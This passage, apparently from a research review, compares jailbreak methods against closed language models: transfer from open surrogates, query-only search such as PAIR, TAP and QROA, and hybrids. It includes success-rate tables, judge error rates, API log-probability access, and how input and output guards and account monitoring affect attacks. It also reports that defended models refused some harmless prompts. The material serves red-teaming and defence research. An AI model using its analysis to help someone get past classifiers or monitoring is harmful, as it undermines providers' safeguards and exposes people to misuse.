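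Attention is visible only to someone with the model's weights, so the attack was run on Qwen3-8B, an open model, and the successful prompts were then reused on two closed models. The table includes AutoRAN, which uses the reasoning of a weakly protected model to attack stronger ones, and ReNeLLM, in which a language model rewrites the request and hides it inside another task.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B, where the search ran | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
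|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 21.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 32.0% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 56.7% | 23.3% | 25.3% |
| AutoRAN | 90.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Attention-guided attack | 96.0% | 64.0% | 71.3% |

The network learned nothing from o4-mini or Gemini, and the attack didn't revise prompts after seeing their answers, so it was purely a transfer attack. The PAIR figures are transfers too, because Lin and colleagues ran PAIR against Qwen and replayed its prompts. The 45-point gap on o4-mini is therefore between two transfer attacks, and it doesn't show that using a surrogate works better than running PAIR directly on o4-mini.

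Much of the gap between PAIR and the attention-guided attack already existed on Qwen. The percentages all fit whole numbers out of 150, so PAIR had 48 successful prompts on Qwen to replay and the attention-guided attack had 144. Of these, 58% of PAIR's and 67% of the attention-guided attack's also worked on o4-mini. On Gemini, PAIR's prompts transferred better, at 85% against 74%. In Chao and colleagues' tests, running PAIR directly doubled its success on GPT-4 and tripled it on Gemini. The same doubling on o4-mini would still leave PAIR well behind, but tripling its success on Gemini would put it ahead. These are guesses from much older models, but they show how much the missing control, running PAIR directly on the closed models, could change the result.

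Lin and colleagues' ablation on Qwen suggests another query-only alternative to hybrid attacks. When they replaced the attention reward with a harmfulness grade from GPT-4, success fell from 96% to 88%, and successful attacks took 2.45 rounds instead of 1.71. That version needs only the target's replies, so an attacker could train it directly on a closed model and would not need the attack to transfer. Training would take roughly 6,000 queries, once, if each step takes one. The attention reward, which requires the model's weights, added 8 points on the open model where the search ran.

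### A filter trained on the target's own answers

An attacker can also filter candidate suffixes before sending them to the target without using an open surrogate model. In *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024) train a small network on the target's answers to earlier suffixes to predict which new ones will work. They call this network a surrogate, but unlike an open model, it starts with no information about how any chatbot behaves.

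In each round, QROA makes many variants of its best suffixes by changing tokens at random. The network ranks the variants, and the attack sends only the top few to the target. A classifier grades each reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the network trains on those grades. To keep the search from getting stuck, the attack also favours suffixes whose value is still uncertain.

This is a search with hard-label access, which looked very difficult in theory because a refused suffix gives no hint of how close it came. Two choices make it workable. The target's replies vary from one call to the next, so a suffix that works one time in five sometimes shows itself, and the network spreads what it learns from one suffix to similar ones. Jawad and colleagues counted a request as a success if its best suffix worked in at least 20% of repeated tries. They tested 50 requests:

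| Query budget per request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 66% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 90% | 42% |
| 30,000 | 92% | 44% |

With the same budget of 25,000 queries as PAL, QROA reached a 90% success rate on a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. PAL, which also used log-probabilities and an open surrogate model, reached at most 84% on two earlier versions. On Llama-2-7B, QROA reached 24%, about the same as RAL's 26% and half of PAL's 48%. The success criteria differ too much to rank the attacks, but the results are consistent with a surrogate helping most when it is closely related to the target.

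QROA needs many queries to find a suffix for a single request, but it can also search for one suffix that works across 20 requests, so an attacker can spread those queries over many requests. Jawad and colleagues tried such suffixes on 50 new requests, using one query per request, and reported success on 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 68% for GPT-4 Turbo and 44% for GPT-4o mini.

QROA still uses some open weights. Its network's first layer, which turns tokens into numbers, comes from an open model such as GPT-2, and its harm classifier is also a downloadable model. Both are general tools, and a newly released chatbot would add little to them.

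### Query-only attacks on current models

Most of these targets are now old, and the strongest query-only result from 2024, random search with self-transfer, needed log-probabilities. Newer studies use only the target's text output. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (October 2026) presents JSB, an attack in which a language model writes the prompts and receives feedback on several aspects of each failed answer instead of a single grade. The paper compares JSB with three other attacks that use a language model to write prompts, and gives every attack ten queries per request.

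On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, JSB succeeded on 66% of requests and TAP on 62%. On GPT-4.1 mini the rates were 78% and 67%. The published averages over three closed models were 54.3% for JSB, 48.0% for TAP and 21.0% for PAIR. These averages imply rates of about 19% for JSB and 15% for TAP on the third model, a Claude 5.5 model. Ten queries, far fewer than a hybrid that swaps tokens could use, were enough for most requests on two of the three targets.

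Among recent closed models, Anthropic's have resisted these attacks best. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that TAP, which uses the target's replies to refine its prompts, produced confirmed jailbreaks in 8.52% of 7,826 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.02% on Claude Fable 5 and 8.75% on Fable 5.1. A static method that disguises the request succeeded in 0.17% of about 50,000 attempts on Opus 4.8. Feedback from the target therefore mattered a great deal on Opus 4.8, but much less on Fable 5.1, where a single persuasive rewording worked in 7.63% of attempts.

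*aiXamine* (2026) scores models' resistance to attack from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Under PAIR, which uses the target's answers to revise its prompts, Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4.1 scored 38 and Gemini 3 scored 20. All four scored about 95 or more against a set of existing jailbreaks that don't adapt. A closed model can resist nearly all published prompts and still be easy to jailbreak with an attack that uses its answers, so a transfer attack is a poor baseline for judging how exposed the model is.

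Query-only search can also get past the separate classifiers that providers put in front of their models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports successful attacks on classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, each of which took 660,000 to 800,000 queries and cost a few hundred dollars.

### How the judge changes the result

Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 answers. The next table gives the error rates of four judges. The last column shows the success rate each judge would report for an attack that truly succeeds on 60% of requests, if the judge reads one answer per request.

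| Judge | Harmless answers marked as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed | Reported rate when the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16% | 7% | 62% |
| Keyword rule from the GCG paper | 23% | 16% | 60% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 47% | 35% |
| Fine-tuned BERT classifier | 4% | 74% | 17% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge because they wanted few false positives, so PAIR's published success rates are probably too low. Comparing them with a hybrid attack's success rates as judged by GPT-4 strongly favors the hybrid.

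False positives also accumulate with more attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 10% of requests with ten attempts each, and on about 60% with 90 attempts. A larger query budget can therefore raise the measured success rate through judge errors as well as real successes, so a person should check the answers marked as successful.

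An attack's measured success can depend on the scoring threshold. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which tests a defence against PAIR, uses a judge that grades answers from 1 to 10. PAIR's official code usually counts only a 10 as a success, and under that rule PAIR would have failed on every request. No run reached 10, so the study also counted 9s.

### How attempt limits and baselines change it

Whether PAIR or TAP does better also varies between studies. TAP did more than twice as well as PAIR in *Diagnose Before You Refine*. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about crime, PAIR drew far more harmful answers than TAP from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. However, the judge model had to be changed during that study, and the paper warns that these results aren't comparable with its main ones. Xu and colleagues found the two attacks tied on Vicuna-7B, at 94% each. Scores for the same attack differ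 between studies too. Against Llama-2-7B, PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests in its own paper and 10% in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tried to remove some of these differences by testing 19 attacks on the same 100 requests with the same judge, and by fixing the number of attempts for each group of attacks. Most usefully, they also sent each request without a jailbreak the same number of times. The table shows some of their results for two closed models.

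| Attack | Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 15 | 7% | 5% |
| GCG, replayed from open models | 15 | 15% | 2% |
| "Adaptive", replayed | 15 | 9% | 44% |
| Plain request | 80 | 11% | 9% |
| TAP | 80 | 36% | 17% |
| ReNeLLM | 80 | 87% | 12% |
| Plain request | 36 | 8% | 6% |
| SeqBreak, fixed templates | 36 | 98% | 60% |

On an easy target, repeating a plain request can work better than a clever attack. Eighty plain requests got a harmful answer from Vicuna in 98% of cases, against 75% for TAP with the same 80 attempts. A paper that compared TAP at its full budget with a single plain request would have credited TAP with most of that 75%. Repetition helped much less on the closed models, where the attacks did outperform repeated plain requests.

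Luo and Han also report a much higher success rate for TAP on Llama 2, 34%, than the 4% that Xu and colleagues and Sitawarin and colleagues give for the 7B chat version. Luo and Han used a different judge and different requests, and plain requests already succeeded 9% of the time in their tests. A hybrid attack that succeeded on 30% of requests to Llama 2 would far exceed the 4% baseline but fall short of the 34% one.

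The rows for attacks replayed from elsewhere don't show a benefit from using a surrogate model. GCG suffixes did slightly better than the plain request on GPT-4o and slightly worse on Claude. "Adaptive" did well on Claude, but it appears to be the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues. They had already transferred a suffix from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude, so a high score doesn't depend on open weights.

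SeqBreak has the best result in both columns. It disguises the request with a set of fixed templates and uses no search, prompt-writing model or surrogate. Luo and Han obtained these rates with the targets' reasoning switched off and before adding any of the filters and other defences they tested, and providers can train against a fixed template once they know it. But while the templates work, an attacker can use them without open weights. On GPT-4o a hybrid could barely improve on SeqBreak, and on Claude Sonnet 4 it would have to beat SeqBreak's 60%, not TAP's 17%.

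## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the comparisons on closed models used services from 2023 to 2025, and some comparisons turned off the target's reasoning. PAL and GCQ also depended on numbers that the provider chose to return. In late 2026 the leading interfaces return less information, classifiers screen the inputs and outputs of many models, and some of the strongest models don't let users turn reasoning off. These changes weaken hybrid and query-only attacks to different degrees.

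### What interfaces return now

PAL and GCQ both use the target's loss to guide their search, so the attacker needs the probability of every token in the phrase they want the target to produce. OpenAI's interface used to return log-probabilities for text the user supplied, so one call could score a whole phrase. Hayase and colleagues report that OpenAI removed this option around September 2023. They then had to rebuild the loss token by token from other features, and the cost grew faster than the length of the phrase.

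In March 2024 OpenAI changed one of those features, which PAL also relied on, and the reconstruction stopped working. Hayase and colleagues wrote that a slower method could still recover the values in May 2024, at a much higher cost. The published prices and query counts for both attacks on GPT-3.5 therefore apply to an interface that existed for about six months.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that, at the time, Cohere returned log-probabilities for all tokens, OpenAI for some, and Anthropic for none.

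Access to log-probabilities is narrower for the newest models. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability options from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in that guide, always use reasoning. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the guide implies that log-probabilities are then available. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

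Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models and then withdrew them from newer ones. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. By April 2026, users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported an error message that the newer models didn't support it. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on the same forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but this one agrees with the error message.

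Anthropic still doesn't seem to provide log-probabilities. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of its guide to using Claude with software written for OpenAI's interface, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

An attacker can't run PAL or GCQ as published on the strongest models from any of these three companies. Older and smaller models may still return the log probabilities that both attacks need, but those models are the closed ones that an open-weight model can most easily replace.

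In June 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI began to offer moderation scores for both the prompt and the reply in a single response. These scores measure how harmful a text looks. A refusal looks harmless however close the model came to complying, so the scores can't replace log-probabilities for measuring an attack's progress while the model keeps refusing.

### Which attack loses more without log-probabilities

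An attacker learns much from a yes-or-no answer only when both outcomes are reasonably likely. If one candidate suffix in 10,000 visibly succeeds, the average query yields about 0.0015 bits of information, so gaining one bit, the information in a fair coin flip, takes about 700 queries. With log-probabilities, an attacker who scores 32 candidates learns which is best, which provides up to 5 bits. At one query per candidate, that is up to about 0.16 bits per query, roughly 100 times as much as the yes-or-no answers provide.

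This hurts both kinds of token search, but it hurts query-only search more, because a query-only attacker guesses at random until the first success. A hybrid attacker can keep using the surrogate's loss to improve a suffix without any help from the target. The attack then becomes a transfer attack with many attempts, in which queries serve only to identify the candidates that work. If the surrogate raises the share of working candidates from one in 10,000 to one in 100, each query yields about 0.08 bits, 55 times as much as before.

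That gain depends on the suffixes transferring, and in the GPT-5 tests by Hofer and colleagues they almost never did.

PAIR and TAP are query-only attacks that work from the target's written replies, so the new restrictions don't affect them. Removing log-probabilities may therefore widen a hybrid's lead over random token search, the comparison in PAL's ablation, but make the hybrid less competitive with the best query-only attack. An attacker who can choose any method would then have less reason to use the token-swapping hybrid.

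Reasoning models pose another difficulty for these hybrid attacks. The usual loss assumes that the answer begins directly after the request, but a reasoning model first writes a long passage that varies from call to call, and the opening of its answer depends on that passage. The loss from a surrogate that answers immediately therefore probably predicts such a model's response less well.

### Safeguards around the model

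The target in most of these experiments was a language model alone. A deployed service often adds an input guard, a classifier that screens the prompt before the model sees it, and an output guard, which checks the answer before the user sees it. A harmful request succeeds only if it gets through every layer, so the overall success rate is

P(success) = P(input passes) × P(model complies) × P(output passes)

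where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A surrogate for the model helps the attacker with the middle term only, and a suffix that raises it may lower the first.

In a hypothetical example, a suffix raises the chance that the model complies from 2% to 40%. The input guard passes the plain request 50% of the time but passes the odd-looking suffix only 5% of the time, and the output guard blocks half of all harmful answers. The plain request then succeeds 0.5% of the time and the request with the suffix 1% of the time. The suffix makes success 20 times as likely against the model alone, but only twice as likely against the full service.

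Guards also make the target's feedback harder to interpret. If the service refuses a request, the attacker may not know whether the input guard, the model or the output guard caused the refusal, and so can't tell whether to change the wording, the request or the form of the answer.

To model the whole service, the attacker would also need surrogates for the guards. Some guard models, such as Llama Guard, are open-weight, so if a company puts one in front of its product, attackers can get an exact copy of that layer. But the large AI companies keep their own production classifiers private.

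The service may also change during an attack. Luo and Han note that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly violate their policies. According to its changelog, OpenAI released a dashboard in June 2026 that shows developers which of their end users had requests blocked. PAL's experiments used a target that stayed the same throughout. On a monitored service, thousands of nearly identical harmful prompts could get the account restricted before the search finished. This is one reason query counts matter and an attacker might prefer to work unobserved on a surrogate.

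### Replayed attacks against layered defences

CASCADE, an evaluation by Luo and Han, tested attacks first on undefended models and then on models with guards. On undefended GPT-3.5, four of the five replayed attacks succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests and the fifth on 74%, compared with 56% for the plain request. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, most of the same attacks did little or no better than the plain request.

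Luo and Han then chose five attacks that had done well and ran them against combinations of defences. Only one of the five, a suffix attack called DSN, clearly used prompts generated with an open surrogate. The table gives the average reduction in the attacks' success rates and, in the last column, the share of 250 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that the defended models refused. Without the defences, the two newer models refused none of these prompts.

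| Defence | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless prompts refused (newer models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 7.2–8.0% |
| Two input guards, a prompt-modifying step and three output guards | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 7.6–8.0% |

These are averages over five attacks, but they limit how well DSN can have done. With an average reduction of 97.4%, the five reductions fall short of 100% by a combined 13 percentage points. Even if DSN accounted for all 13, the strongest defence cut DSN's success by at least 87% on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. On GPT-5.4 mini, none of the five attacks succeeded on any request. The lightest defence's average reduction of 86.7% is compatible with a reduction of only a third for DSN.

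One of the input guards flags text that a language model assigns low probability, so it is suited to catching nonsense suffixes. Used alone, it reduced attack success by 19.2% on average. It may have stopped one attack method in five almost completely and missed the others, as might be expected if only DSN used an obviously strange suffix, but the average doesn't show whether this happened.

The three combinations of defences lowered the models' win rate in a standard test of answer quality by 8% to 10% on average, and the strongest added about two seconds to a response.

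Luo and Han selected the attacks for their success on undefended models, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks designed to beat particular defences. The results therefore show that guards stop most replayed prompts, but they don't show how well a hybrid attack would do if it used queries to adapt to the guards. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a query-only attack, has already defeated deployed guards.

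Luo and Han say they mostly avoided the most advanced closed models because almost no attack worked on them in pilot runs, which left too few successful attacks for any defence to reduce. Researchers need a target that attacks can sometimes beat, so published comparisons will tend to use easier targets than the services that matter most.

### What skilled attackers use

Benchmarks show what researchers' attacks can do, but people who break into real services may prefer other methods. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much 28 jailbreaks damage a model's answers. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, drew on submissions to its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses, as well as expert testers at the British and American government AI safety institutes and published work. The table counts the entries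 in their catalogue, which classes jailbreaks that disguise text by encoding it as ciphers.

| Source | Jailbreaks | Ciphers | Strings found by automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Government testers | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Papers and online posts | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 19 | 2 |

The two strings in the catalogue found by automated search are a GCG suffix and a Boundary Point prefix, both from published papers. The GCG suffix is the only entry known to depend on an open model's gradients. The 20 jailbreaks from bounty hunters and government testers rely on encodings, role-play and disguised instructions. Eight entries in the catalogue also disguise the model's answer, which makes sense for an attacker who has to get past an output guard as well as the model.

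Zhu and colleagues say that none of the 28 jailbreaks in the catalogue requires a language model to construct. This describes how someone applies a finished jailbreak, by putting a request into a template and, for ciphers, encoding it first. It doesn't show how the inventor found the template. A bounty hunter may have tried dozens of versions on an open model before submitting one, and the catalogue would not show those attempts.

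The sample is therefore good evidence that skilled people can build strong attacks on a closed model without a token search, and weak evidence about how often they use open models along the way. It has other limits too:

- *Selection.* Zhu and colleagues chose the jailbreaks to cover a broad range of techniques, so the 19 ciphers don't measure how common ciphers are.
- *Target.* They tested only Claude models, and attackers developed many of these jailbreaks against Anthropic's bioweapon safeguards. Since Claude's interface returns no log-probabilities, anyone working on it had less reason to try a search like PAL's.
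- *Permission.* Bounty hunters and government testers attack with the provider's consent. A criminal has more to fear from monitoring and might do more of the work on an open model.
- *Age.* Most of the jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

Zhu and colleagues also sent 25 harmful biology prompts through each jailbreak and checked whether the latest deployed classifier blocked the exchange. Only one jailbreak, which was not GCG, often got past the classifier and did little damage to the model's answers. GCG suffixes hardly damaged the answers, so the classifier must have blocked most of the prompts that used them. This supports the idea that a surrogate for the model poorly predicts whether an attack will work on the whole system, although nobody had optimised those suffixes against the classifier.

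GCG does little damage to the model's abilities, which is still a point in favour of token attacks. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Nikolić and colleagues, who found that attacks that rewrite the request with a language model, including PAIR and TAP, had a "jailbreak tax", or loss of ability under a jailbreak, of over 90% on older models. Rewriting a request can change the original question, while adding a suffix leaves it intact. Comparisons that count any harmful answer as a success may therefore overstate how well PAIR and TAP perform relative to a hybrid that swaps tokens. The most complex ciphers also do a lot of damage, and some that often got past the classifier reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

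### Whether a narrower gap makes better surrogates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of open ones in ability. A surrogate also needs to respond to an attack as the target does, and two models with similar benchmark scores can refuse quite differently.

Earlier experiments suggest that a surrogate's ability isn't the main factor in how well attacks transfer. Vicuna was much weaker than GPT-3.5 but worked well as a surrogate for it and very poorly for Claude 2. Attack conversations found on gpt-oss-120B transferred much better to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash than to two Claude models. The gap between open and closed models doesn't fully explain that difference.

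The effect of a narrower gap may depend on how open models catch up. Training an open model on a closed model's answers should make it more like that model. A developer who instead relies on their own new data and methods could close the gap without producing a better surrogate for anyone else's model.

For some attacks, though, the surrogate's ability matters. Zhu and colleagues compared transcripts from three Claude models and found that the most capable, Opus 4.5, could read ciphers that the smallest, Haiku 4.5, could not. An attacker who tested such a cipher on a weak open model would get only confused replies and might discard a jailbreak that works on the target. A stronger open model could show whether the cipher is readable, even if it could not show whether the target would refuse.

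A narrower gap between open and closed models also gives attackers less reason to attack a closed one. With the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting scored within a few percentage points of an unjailbroken Opus 4.5 on four of five biology benchmarks. By contrast, Nikolić and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards barely reduces its ability. On these tests, an attacker with an open model as good as Opus 4.5 would therefore gain little from jailbreaking Opus 4.6.

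The best jailbreaks reduce performance less, so a skilled attacker would still gain something from the closed model. But these results come from multiple-choice questions, and the loss may be greater on longer work. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even on a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. If that holds for other tasks, an open model could be more than one version behind the best closed one and still be the better choice for an attacker.
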